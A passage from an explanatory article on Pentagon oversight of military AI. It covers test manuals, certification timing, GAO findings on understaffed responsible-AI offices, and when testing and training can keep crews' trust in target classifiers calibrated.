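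Programmes must also write model cards that describe a model's capabilities and limits, so the Pentagon already requires part of what ARI proposes for certification. ARI wants certification before any contract award because it thinks the chances of meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. But engineers may retrain the network several times before a crew uses it, so a certificate issued that early could describe an outdated version.

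The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the kind of training described at the start, and excludes generative AI until test methods mature. It could therefore cover Maven's image classifiers but not the language model that ran on the platform during the war with Iran. For earlier stages of testing, the Pentagon has published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a second guidebook (2025) on autonomous systems.

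Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 and a similar American framework because they call for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions.

### The staff to carry them out

The Pentagon has been cutting some of the posts these rules depend on, or leaving them vacant. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, which had issued the manual five months earlier, to cut its staff by about half.

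In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. The strategy set new timelines for AI development and directed the department to measure how new AI affects its missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Also in January, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

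Delaying a new classifier is harmful if it makes fewer errors than the one in service, because crews must keep using the worse one during testing. But the army needs tests to find out whether the new one is better in the conditions where the army will fight.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division supporting their responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by then, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to share advice between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but a GAO representative said on 22 October that it had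 done neither. An earlier GAO recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

The division mainly provides guidance and tools, while the services run their own tests, so these vacancies don't show that testers skipped any particular trial. GAO surveyed ten AI projects, including some for automatic target recognition. Officials on four said the requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. Ten projects are a small share of 378, and some were at an early stage. But if an army doesn't monitor a fielded classifier, it won't learn that conditions have changed, and its crews' training will be based on test results that no longer match the classifier's performance.

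### When the reply holds

Testing and training are most likely to restore calibrated trust among analysts who label drone video of the same region for months. Their conditions change slowly, and commanders can have someone establish what a sample of the objects really were. Testers can hold back new versions of the classifier until they pass fresh trials, and instructors can update their examples of failure. The analysts also usually have time to check the images, so they can act on what they have learned.

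An air-defence crew in the first week of a war has few of these advantages. The enemy may use aircraft and decoys that nobody recorded in peacetime, so even 300,000 peacetime trials would not establish the error rate in that week. The crew can still benefit if the software or an officer can warn that conditions are outside the tested range, and if the crew has a safe alternative, such as another sensor or a call to a neighbouring battery. Without an alternative, a well-trained crew will know that the label is doubtful but still have to make a decision.

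A rule-based system would also face aircraft and decoys that its testers had not anticipated. Its advantage is that an instructor can explain its criteria to the crew, and the criteria stay the same until an engineer edits them. But this helps only if the army trains crews accordingly. If the US Army had taught Patriot crews about the misclassification that its testers found before 2003, the crew that fired on the Tornado would at least have known that the symbol on its display could mean a friendly jet.
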